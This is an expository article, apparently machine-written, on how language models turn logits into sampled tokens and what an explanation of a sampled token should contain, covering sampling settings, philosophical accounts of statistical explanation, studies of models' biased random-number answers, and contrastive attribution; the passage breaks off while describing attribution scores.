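# Explaining why a language model produced a sampled token

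## How a model's scores become a sampled token

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it scores every token it could write next, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses those probabilities to draw one token at random. Two runs of the same model on the same question can therefore produce different answers. An explanation of a sampled token has to say why that token was drawn, and it has to take some position on the tokens that could have been drawn instead. Researchers disagree about what the explanation should contain, and much of the disagreement stems from details of how the draw works.

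A language model produces text one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, explains that a token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and that each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software appends each new token to the text, and the model then scores the whole vocabulary again with the longer text as its input. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" to mean the procedures that turn a model's probabilities into finished text. Whoever runs the model controls decoding through a few settings, and some of those settings determine which tokens can be produced.

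### From logits to probabilities

Practitioners call the raw score of a token its logit. It can be any real number, positive or negative. The network condenses the text so far into one long vector h, and it holds a learned vector w(v) for each token v in the vocabulary. The logit is the dot product of the two vectors plus a learned constant:

z(v) = w(v) · h + b(v)

The token vectors are fixed after training, but h changes with the text, so the same token can score high after one sentence and low after another.

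The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total over every token w in the vocabulary:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Software often reports the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, which equals z(v) − ln Σ exp(z(w)). A token's logit therefore differs from its log-probability by a constant that is the same for every token. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out. A logit of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, but a gap of 1 between two logits means that the token with the higher logit is about 2.72 times as probable as the other.

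A toy model has only four tokens in its vocabulary and receives the text "The capital of Australia is". Its logits, invented for this example, are 3 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney", 1 for "Melbourne" and 0 for "a" (which might begin "a planned city"). Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. The log-probability of "Sydney" is 2 − ln 31.19, or −1.44. The decoder samples "Sydney", a wrong answer that had a nearly one in four chance of being drawn.

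Those four probabilities are the model distribution, which is the softmax of the unmodified logits. Temperature, truncation, penalties and masks can change these probabilities before the decoder draws a token, and the result is the sampling distribution. The two distributions are the same only when every setting is neutral.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

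p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

A temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between logits. In the example, the probabilities become 0.865, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.002, and "Canberra" goes from 2.7 times as probable as "Sydney" to 7.4 times. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps and gives probabilities of 0.455, 0.276, 0.167 and 0.102. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that most defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0. In July 2026, La Rosa found a default of 0.8 in the code of llama.cpp (a popular program for running models on one's own machine) and 1.0 in the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic.

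At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some chance of being sampled, which is a problem when the vocabulary is large. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that text sampled from GPT-2 Large's unaltered distribution drifted into incoherence. The paper attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold too much probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

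The remedy is truncation, which sets the probability of some tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one again. The common truncation rules differ in how they choose which tokens to remove.

Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, the toy model can write only "Canberra" (0.731) or "Sydney" (0.269). *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-k with k = 10 to keep very unlikely words out of generated stories. Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every position, since the number of sensible continuations can range from one to hundreds.

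"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposes top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 in the example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" add up to only 0.881, so the rule also keeps "Melbourne", for a total of 0.968, and removes "a". Dividing each remaining probability by 0.968 then raises "Canberra" to 0.665, "Sydney" to 0.245 and "Melbourne" to 0.090.

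Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps each token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. In the example, a fraction of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.064, and again only "a" falls below it. A fraction of 0.2 raises the threshold to 0.129 and also removes "Melbourne".

These rules all matter for explaining the output because they make some tokens impossible rather than just unlikely. Under top-p 0.9, the system could have produced "Melbourne" instead of "Sydney", but it could not have produced "a", whatever the random draw. The model distribution gives "Melbourne" a probability of 0.087 and "a" a probability of 0.032, but doesn't show that the cutoff falls between them. It is therefore correct to list "a" among the tokens the system might have written if there was no truncation, but not if this cutoff applied.

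Truncation can also make the top token certain. With top-p set to 0.6, "Canberra" reaches the threshold alone, so a token with a model probability of 0.644 becomes the only one possible. The wrong answer can no longer be sampled, although the model scores it exactly as before. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows that for any p above one half, top-p leaves a single candidate exactly when the top token's own probability reaches p. The paper studies models that repeat a line until the length limit. Chen and Wang fed eleven open models the same sentence or line up to 200 times and measured the probability of another copy. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages had only one candidate at every token in the last ten repetitions. Without truncation, this never happened. The model still gave other continuations small probabilities in these loops, but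 top-p removed them.

Truncation also has a theoretical defence. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a non-zero probability in the true distribution of language. This guarantee is modest because it doesn't exclude errors that people make in writing, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

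### Penalties and masks

Other settings act on particular tokens. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text. *CTRL* (2019), the paper on an early language model of that name, proposed dividing those logits by a factor θ of about 1.2. Plain division backfires on negative logits, because −3 divided by 1.2 is −2.5, which is higher than before. Current software therefore divides positive logits by θ and multiplies negative ones:

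z′(v) = z(v)/θ if z(v) ≥ 0, and z(v) · θ if z(v) < 0

*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) describes a defect in this version. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, but it can change the penalty's effect by changing which logits are positive. Suppose "Sydney" has come up in the conversation and the toy logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0. With θ = 1.2, the penalty lowers its logit from 2 to 1.67 and its probability to 0.182. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the model distribution unchanged, but the logit of "Sydney" is then −3, the penalty lowers it to −3.6, and its probability becomes 0.146.

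Hollows ran five real models twice each, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other, and always took the top token. At θ = 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. That figure overstates how often the shift changes the token at any single step, because once two texts diverge, they stay different. But the median first difference came within ten tokens on four of the five models. So under this penalty, working out the chance a token had requires the raw logits as well as the model distribution and the list of settings.

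Presence and frequency penalties avoid the problem by subtracting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives them in one line:

z′(v) = z(v) − α · count(v) − β · [1 if v has appeared, otherwise 0]

Here α is the frequency penalty, which grows with each use of the token, and β is the presence penalty, which applies once. With β = 1 and α = 0, "Sydney" drops to a logit of 1 and a probability of 0.102. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change that probability. In Hollows's paired runs, a presence penalty of 1 produced no differences.

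When the output has to follow a format, such as valid JSON or one option from a menu, the software works out which tokens can legally come next and blocks the rest with a grammar mask. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the mask as 0 for each allowed token and minus infinity for every other. Adding the mask to the logits gives each blocked token a probability of exactly zero. If a badly designed form offered only "Sydney" and "Melbourne", the toy model would answer "Sydney" with probability 0.731. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), a paper on building such masks during generation, says the technique's guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

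Masking the model's output gives a different distribution from sampling without a mask and keeping only the valid outputs. Suppose the grammar accepts exactly two answers, "Canberra." and "Sydney.", each with a full stop, and the model would follow "Canberra" with a full stop 90% of the time but "Sydney" only 10% of the time, because it usually goes on to add the state. The mask checks only whether the first token can begin a valid answer. Both tokens can, so "Sydney" gets a probability of 0.269. Among the valid unmasked outputs, however, "Sydney." would have a weight of 0.237 × 0.1 against 0.644 × 0.9 for "Canberra.", or about 4% of the total. *Attention Meets Reachability* states the general point that exact conditioning has to weight each token by the chance of finishing validly from there. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with 17 valid strings that are equally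 probable under the model but not after masking.

### The order of the settings

A list of settings does not fully determine the sampling distribution, because the order in which they are applied also matters. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, applying temperature first raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.865. That exceeds the 0.8 threshold on its own, so top-p removes every other token. If top-p is applied first, "Canberra" has only its original probability of 0.644, so "Sydney" stays in, and temperature then gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.119.

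| Settings, in order | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (model distribution) | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.8, then temperature 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |

So "Sydney" comes out about one time in eight with one order and never with the other. Anyone who knows this and sees "Sydney" can infer which order the software used.

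Both orders are widely used. Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, three common open-source packages for running models, apply temperature before truncation, while llama.cpp applies it after, according to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Aboulalaâ calls the order a convention, which seems right because there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

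La Rosa notes that the order of temperature and truncation matters for top-p and min-p but not for top-k. Temperature changes the probabilities that top-p and min-p use, but it never changes the ranking of the tokens, which is all top-k uses. Truncation rules can also interfere with one another. By default llama.cpp runs top-k before top-p, and Chen and Wang point out that top-p then works with probabilities that top-k has already scaled up. In the toy case, top-k 2 raises "Canberra" from 0.644 to 0.731, so a following top-p of 0.7 removes "Sydney". If top-p runs first, both rules keep "Sydney".

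How much the order of temperature and truncation matters depends on the temperature. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that survived truncation across ten models, with temperature applied first. Under top-p 0.9, the median was 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2, because the higher temperature flattens the probabilities and it then takes most of the vocabulary to reach 90%. With truncation first, the surviving set is the same as at temperature 1. At ordinary temperatures, the order's effect on answers looks small. La Rosa tried both orders on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 accuracy differed by at most 4 points on the seven models in the main comparison. But accuracy is an average over many texts, so it can stay almost the same even when the order determines whether a particular token, such as "Sydney", could be sampled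 at all.

Records of a model's output do not always show which distribution their probabilities come from. The vLLM documentation, which lists the sampler's steps in order, describes a mode that returns log-probabilities computed from the raw logits, before any mask or penalty. A record made in that mode shows −1.44 for "Sydney" whether the probability of sampling it was 0.237, 0.245 or 0.119.

### The draw

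Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the toy model answers "Canberra" every time. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts this setting usually switches to greedy decoding. Sampling requires a random number. The simplest method lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. With neutral settings, "Canberra" covers the line up to 0.644, "Sydney" runs from there to 0.881, "Melbourne" runs to 0.968, and "a" covers the rest. (Many programs use Gumbel-max sampling, which adds separate noise to each token's score and picks the token with the largest sum. Each token has the same probability of being picked as in the simpler method.) The random number comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random and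 whose starting state is set by a value called the seed. With the same seed and the same number of earlier draws, the generator produces the same next number. If the model, the text, the settings and the numerical details of the computation also stay fixed, the run repeats exactly and produces "Sydney" again.

### Three things "why this token?" can mean

Someone who asks why the model produced "Sydney" may want to know why that token was likely. The answer must explain what in the text and the network gave this wrong city a logit of 2, and how the sampling settings then affected its probability of 0.237.

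The person may instead want to know why the model produced "Sydney" rather than another token, and the answer depends on which other token they mean. "Melbourne" had a lower logit, so it was less likely to be sampled. "Canberra" had a higher logit and was more likely, but the random draw selected "Sydney". Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 excluded "a" before the draw.

A third reader may want to know why the model answered "Sydney" this time, when with the same settings it answers "Canberra" in most runs. The logits are the same in every run, so they cannot explain the difference. It comes from the random number, which, as Aboulalaâ remarks, carries no information about language.

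There are six main views of what an explanation of a sampled token should contain, and they answer different ones of these questions.

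## The view that the probabilities and settings are the whole explanation

On the simplest of these views, the logits, the settings and the resulting sampling distribution fully explain a sampled token. With neutral settings, the toy model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.237, and the decoder drew it. On this view, there is no further reason why "Sydney" came out in this run, because the draw was random.

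### Hempel's requirement and the replies to it

The defence of this view comes from the philosophy of science in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument showing that the event was to be expected. When the laws in the argument are statistical, the event follows only with some probability, and Hempel required that probability to be high. In one of his examples, penicillin explains a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection because nearly all patients treated with it recover. On this account, nobody can explain why the model produced "Sydney", and it is doubtful whether anyone could explain even "Canberra", which had a probability of 0.644.

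Hempel's requirement is harder to defend for long texts. Suppose each of the 500 tokens in an answer had a probability of 0.9 when the decoder drew it. The probability of the whole answer is 0.9 to the power of 500, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²³. The requirement might allow an explanation of each token, but not of the whole answer, however ordinary the answer is.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the requirement in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference* (1969). He argued that when a random process such as coin tossing produces a result, the explanation is a description of the process and its probabilities, which covers unlikely results as well as likely ones. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, heads is the better bet, but someone who knows how the coin behaves understands a toss that lands tails just as well as one that lands heads.

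Wesley Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), replaced the requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable with the requirement that it cite the factors relevant to the outcome. His method takes a broad class of cases and divides it by every factor that changes the outcome's probability. The explanation consists of the probability in each resulting group and the group the case belongs to. A factor can belong in the explanation even if it made the outcome less likely. For example, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.237 to 0.183, so an explanation of "Sydney" has to include the temperature.

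Peter Railton held that explaining a chance event takes more than stating its probability. The main example in his *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) is a uranium nucleus that emits an alpha particle, an event with a minute probability in any short period. The explanation derives that probability from the physical theory of nuclear decay, then adds that this nucleus did decay. Railton held that such an account leaves nothing out, because no further fact settled when the nucleus would decay. Hempel himself withdrew the high-probability requirement in a postscript he wrote in 1976.

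A language model's draw differs from nuclear decay in one important way. The pseudo-random generator is deterministic, so anyone who knew its internal state could say in advance whether "Sydney" would come out. By Salmon's rule, the division into groups would have to continue until it took that state into account, and Railton meant his model for processes that are truly indeterministic. A defender of the view can answer that the state of the generator has nothing to do with Australia, the prompt or the network, so leaving it out loses nothing that most people want to know. That seems right for most purposes. It does mean, though, that the draw counts as chance only because the explanation stops before it reaches the generator. (Whether these facts also explain why the decoder drew "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" is a separate dispute about comparisons.)

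### Reading a token's probability stage by stage

In practice, the view amounts to a procedure. Suppose the toy model runs at a temperature of 0.7, followed by top-p at 0.9. The procedure starts with the model distribution, where "Sydney" has a probability of 0.237 and ranks second of four. (This is the probability of the token, and the model could express the same mistake in other words.) Next comes the entropy, which measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

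H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The entropy here is 0.95 nats. Raising e to that power gives 2.6, so the distribution is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.6 equally probable tokens. Entropy helps interpret the sampled token's rank, because sampling the second-ranked token is unremarkable when several tokens have similar probabilities but surprising when the top token has a probability of 99%.

The procedure then applies each setting in the order the software uses.

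| Stage | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | a | Equivalent number of equal choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model distribution | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 2.6 |
| After temperature 0.7 | 0.763 | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 2.0 |
| After top-p 0.9 | 0.807 | 0.193 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

Temperature made "Sydney" less likely. Top-p then raised its probability slightly by removing "Melbourne" and "a" and redistributing their combined 5.4% between "Sydney" and "Canberra", the only two tokens left.

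Anyone with access to the system can test this explanation. In 1,000 fresh runs, "Sydney" should come out 193 times, give or take 25. If it came out 240 times, something in the explanation would be wrong, perhaps because the software ignored the temperature.

Similar arithmetic lies behind Aboulalaâ's point about implausible tokens in long texts. If tokens that would spoil the text hold 1% of the sampling distribution at every step, the probability that at least one turns up in n tokens is

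1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad token passes one half at 69 tokens and reaches 63% at 100 and 99.3% at 500. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the chance stays at 1% whatever came before. A bad token at one particular position is unlikely, but 500 tokens contain five on average. Even Hempel, who required a statistical explanation to make its outcome highly probable, would have accepted an explanation of why a text that long contains a bad token.

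### Telling the model's variation from the sampler's

Counting the answers from repeated runs doesn't show where their pattern comes from. If a model names the same city in 95 runs out of 100, its logits may favour that city overwhelmingly, or the settings may have suppressed other cities that were fairly likely in the model distribution. Requests for random numbers are a good test case because the correct distribution is known in advance.

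Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for one value per call and repeated each request many times, usually 1,024. When they switched off the reasoning text of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and asked for a uniform draw from 1 to 100, it returned only 42. The paper's standard settings for Qwen3 were a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20. Such settings can turn a strong preference into a certainty. If 42 were a single token with only one alternative, a model probability of 0.86 would be enough for temperature and top-p together to eliminate the alternative. An unbroken run of 42s therefore doesn't prove that the logits were completely one-sided.

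Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, got around this problem by computing the probabilities instead of counting answers. The method takes each way of spelling an integer n, with or without a leading space, multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, and multiplies the result by the probability that the model then stops:

P(n) = Σ [ Π P(next token of the spelling) ] × P(stop)

Without the last factor, the first digit of "17" could count as an answer of "1". Ansari applied this method to 18 lines of open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, under 29 combinations of settings. In a check of 5,000 answers sampled from one model, the most common number had a share of 0.587, compared with a computed share of 0.579.

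The results suggest that the skew comes mainly from the logits. At temperature 1 with no truncation, Qwen3-8B put 97.6% of its probability on 17 when asked for a number from 1 to 30. (All shares here are out of the valid answers.) Ansari measured how far each distribution was from uniform with the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to other integers to make the distribution uniform. For 30 integers, it ranges from 0 to 0.967. Adding top-p 0.95 at temperature 1 raised it by a median of only 0.035, and never by more than 0.082. Qwen3-8B's strong skew toward 42 in the other experiment therefore probably came mostly from the logits too, although the prompt and the range were different.

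That median covers only truncation, however, and temperature is also a setting. In Ansari's figures for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the most likely number from 1 to 30 had a share of 0.358 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the share to 0.579. Adding top-p 0.95 raised it to 0.799 and cut the possible integers from 30 to 5. Someone who saw only the final answers might attribute all of that concentration to the network, when more than half of it came from the settings.

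Ansari also ran this case on a second machine that stores numbers in a different format. Before truncation, the probability was nearly the same on both machines, at 0.579 and 0.581. After truncation, it was 0.799 on the first machine, which kept 5 integers, and 0.683 on the second, which kept 11. Tiny rounding differences near the cutoff changed which integers were kept. Greedy decoding is similarly sensitive when the top two candidates are almost tied, and the top candidate differed between the two machines in 8 of 125 comparisons. A truncated probability may therefore be accurate only for the hardware and software that produced it.

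Comparing versions of the same model provides further evidence that the concentration lies in the network. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned version was further from uniform. For Google's Gemma-3-4b, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 directly. OLMo3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

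### Why changing the settings did not repair the draws

Changing the settings might correct a bias even if the settings didn't cause it, and several groups have tried this. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for values from 15 probability distributions, making 1,000 separate calls for each at temperature 1 with no truncation. Ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution, and the eleventh passed on one. They then tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 and top-p values from 0.9 to 1 on GPT-4o and Gemma-3. In separate calls, only GPT-4o passed, on one distribution at temperature 1.2.

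Gu and colleagues raised the temperature much further, to 10. Higher temperatures brought the counts closer to the target, but the models still failed the tests and increasingly failed to put the number in the required format.

The logits show why these attempts failed. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. The logit of A was 14.75 higher than that of B, whereas odds of 0.7 to 0.3 correspond to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Since temperature divides the gap, the temperature needed is

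T = 14.75 / 0.85 ≈ 17

OpenAI's interface allowed a maximum temperature of 2. A temperature of 17 would also shrink every other logit gap in the vocabulary, so thousands of irrelevant tokens would crowd out both letters. A mask that allowed only A and B would prevent this, but someone would have to work out the right temperature for each request. When Jang and colleagues asked for 1 and 5 with equal probability, the logit gap was 9.21, and no finite temperature makes tokens with unequal logits equally probable. Top-k and top-p can't help, because they only remove candidates.

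When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the requested probabilities in a single reply, its figures were within 0.05 of the target on all five tasks, by the distance measure Ansari used, so misunderstanding the request wasn't the cause. They also had it think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters passed the tests once the prompt supplied a random number to convert. The randomness has to come from outside the network, and the decoder's random number can produce variety only where the logits give several tokens a reasonable chance.

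How much the probabilities and settings leave to the random draw depends on the model. Jang and colleagues asked several models for a random integer from 1 to 100. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in every one. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls and used 59 different numbers. The draw therefore explains almost nothing about why Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 47, but a good deal about why GPT-5.4 produced 73.

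### What users can find out

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every logit, but users of hosted models depend on what the provider returns. OpenAI's interface gave Jang and colleagues the log-probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens at each step of GPT-4o's output. They requested these at temperature 0 and found finite gaps, such as the 14.75 between A and B. If OpenAI had calculated the figures after applying that temperature, every token except the top one would have had a probability of zero, and the gaps below the top token would have been infinite. GPT-4o's log-probabilities therefore appear to describe the model distribution before temperature is applied.

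A list of 20 entries is enough for much of the procedure. It gives the probability and rank of each listed token. If two of these tokens survive truncation and no penalty applies, the difference between their log-probabilities, divided by the temperature, is their log-odds in the sampling distribution. Calculating the exact entropy requires the whole vocabulary, but subtracting the 20 probabilities from 1 gives the total probability of the tokens not listed.

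Other hosted models have given users less access to probabilities and settings. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, the model had temperature and top-p fixed at 1 and did not return log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's documentation. Through 2025, Anthropic's interface accepted a temperature but returned no log-probabilities, while Google's Vertex AI service returned them for some Gemini models. The default temperatures that La Rosa found come from general API references, and a setting listed there may not work with every model. These options vary by model, so users need to check the documentation for the exact version.

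Without log-probabilities, a user can still repeat the request and count the answers. In the example with temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, a user could estimate the 0.193 probability of "Sydney" to within about 6 percentage points from 200 runs. Rare tokens are harder to detect, since a token with a 1% chance has a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 runs. The counts describe the sampling distribution, but a user who knows the temperature T can also estimate the odds between any two tokens in the model distribution by raising their sampled odds to the power of T. This works if both tokens survived truncation and, again, if no penalty applies. In this example, "Canberra" is 4.17 times as likely as "Sydney" after the settings are applied and 2.72 times as likely before, since 4.17 to the power of 0.7 is 2.72.

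Reasoning models complicate this explanation because they write a long working text before they answer. Gu and colleagues point out that the value may already be settled in that text. If the working ends with "so the capital is Sydney", the answer token may have a probability close to 1, and the draw that led to Sydney came much earlier. The working isn't always a reliable guide to the answer, though. In one of their examples, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working gave 3, and the model then answered 8.

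### How likely, but not why

The main objection to this view is that a probability shows how likely a token was but not what made it likely. The tuned version of Gemma-3-4b is the clearest example. When Ansari asked it for a random number from 1 to 30 and started its reply with "Answer: ", it gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. That is high enough to meet even Hempel's requirement, and the settings and the draw had no real influence. But none of this explains why the number is 17. The base model had given 17 slightly less than the 1-in-30 chance it would have in a uniform draw. Tuning doesn't always make 17 the most likely answer either, since it changed the most likely answer in Qwen3-1.7B from 17 to 15.

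Defenders reply that why the network assigned those probabilities is a separate question. The network computes its logits deterministically, so they have to be explained by the text, the weights and the training. They claim only that the draw itself leaves nothing more to explain. Experiments can address why the network assigns the probabilities it does. Jang and colleagues took the difference between the weights of a base model and those of its tuned version and added varying amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability of the top answer rose steadily, from 0.59 with none of the difference to 0.95 with 125% of it. This is evidence about what makes one answer so likely, and it could not have come from reading the probabilities alone.

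The reply succeeds for the draw, but it implies that the probabilities and settings are not the whole explanation. Railton required the probability to follow from a theory of the mechanism, and Salmon later decided that statistical relevance explains little without an account of the causes behind it. We can derive the 0.237 for "Sydney" from the logits and settings, but the derivation starts from a logit of 2, and the objector wants to know what produced that logit.

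## The view that an explanation must compare two tokens

A logit of 2 means nothing on its own, so supporters of a second view explain the difference between two tokens' logits. On their view, the question "why did the model write 'Sydney'?" is incomplete until someone names an alternative token, and the answer depends on whether that token is "Canberra", "Melbourne" or "a".

The idea comes from philosophy. The 2011 doctoral thesis *Explanation and determination* calls it commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve such contrasts, often unstated. Peter Lipton held that explaining why one thing happened rather than another means finding a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. In his example, Jones has paresis (a late complication of syphilis) and Smith doesn't, because only Jones had syphilis. Sober replies in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and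 the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that some contrasts have a single cause. A coin's bias toward heads explains both why it landed heads and why it didn't land tails. Language models fit Sober's pattern better, since the same vector h produces the logits of both tokens.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to language models. In one example, GPT-2 predicted "barking" after the text "Can you stop the dog from". Ordinary attribution methods, which score each input word for its influence on the output, usually give the highest score to the last word, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" came next, but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". When Yin and Neubig compared "barking" with "crying", the word "dog" stood out. When they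 compared it with "walking", "stop" stood out. They call the alternative token the foil.

### The odds between two tokens

The comparison has a simple mathematical form. At temperature T, the odds of token A against token B are

p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A)/T) / exp(z(B)/T) = exp((z(A) − z(B)) / T)

The odds between two tokens depend only on the temperature and the difference between their logits. Softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so the other tokens in the vocabulary don't affect the odds. For "Sydney" against "Canberra", the logit difference is −1, which gives odds of 0.37 at temperature 1 and 0.24 at temperature 0.7.

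Truncation multiplies the probabilities of all the remaining tokens by the same factor, so that factor also cancels if both tokens remain. If top-p removes one of them, the odds become zero or infinite regardless of the logit difference. A penalty that acts on only one of the two tokens changes the logit difference, so the formula must use the logits after the penalty.

Comparing two tokens leaves less to explain because the other tokens cancel out of the odds. If the logit of "Melbourne" rose from 1 to 3, the probability of "Sydney" would fall from 0.237 to 0.152, but its odds relative to "Canberra" would stay at 0.37. An explanation of the probability of "Sydney" therefore has to account for "Melbourne" as well.

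### The average foil in a log-probability

Many attribution methods don't specify a foil. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for example, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and divides the credit for that sum among the input tokens. This explanation contains a comparison, even though it appears to be about the answer alone.

The log-probability of token A is

ln p(A) = z(A) − ln Σ exp(z(w))

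Gradient methods measure how fast a quantity changes when the vectors that represent the input words change slightly. The gradient of the second term is Σ exp(z(w)) ∇z(w) divided by Σ exp(z(w)). Each exponential divided by the total is a probability, so

∇ ln p(A) = ∇z(A) − Σ p(w) ∇z(w)

This is the token's own logit gradient minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the same expression can also take the form

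∇ ln p(A) = Σ p(w) [∇z(A) − ∇z(w)]

Each term compares A with one token of the vocabulary, and the comparison of A with itself is zero. An ordinary log-probability attribution therefore already compares the token with an average foil. (At another temperature T, the weights are the probabilities at that temperature, and the expression is divided by T.) For "Sydney", the alternatives have a total weight of 0.763, of which "Canberra" has 0.644, or 84%. Naming "Canberra" as the foil should therefore change the attribution only moderately. Naming a foil should matter more for a token like "barking", where many verbs share the remaining probability.

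The total weight of the foils is 1 − p(A), so the gradient shrinks toward zero as p(A) approaches 1. When p(A) is 0.999, this weight is 0.001. The gradient of a logit difference is not scaled by this weight, so a named foil is useful for studying tokens that the model produces with probability near 1.

Two other methods also work without a named foil. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces chosen prompt tokens with a neutral end-of-text marker and divides the resulting change in a response's score into signed contributions that sum to the total. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares a response's probability given a particular prompt token with its probability when that token could have been anything. Both start from probabilities, so a prompt token that raised every logit equally would get no credit.

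Attributing a raw logit does not provide this protection. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, traces how much each earlier token adds, through the attention layers, to the logit of the top-scoring token. By this measure, a word that raised all logits by 5 would look very influential, although it would not affect which token the decoder samples.

### Scoring the words of the prompt

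Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods by replacing the output for one token with the difference between two. Using logits as the output, and writing d for z(A) − z(B) and xᵢ for the vector of input word i, the scores are

- gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of ∇ᵢd
- gradient times input: ∇ᵢd · xᵢ
- input erasure: d(full input) − d(input with xᵢ set to zero)

The gradient norm shows how sensitive the difference is to a word, but not which token the word favours. Gradient times input has a sign, so it separates words that support A from words that support B. Erasure measures the effect of a word directly, but requires running the model once more for every word.

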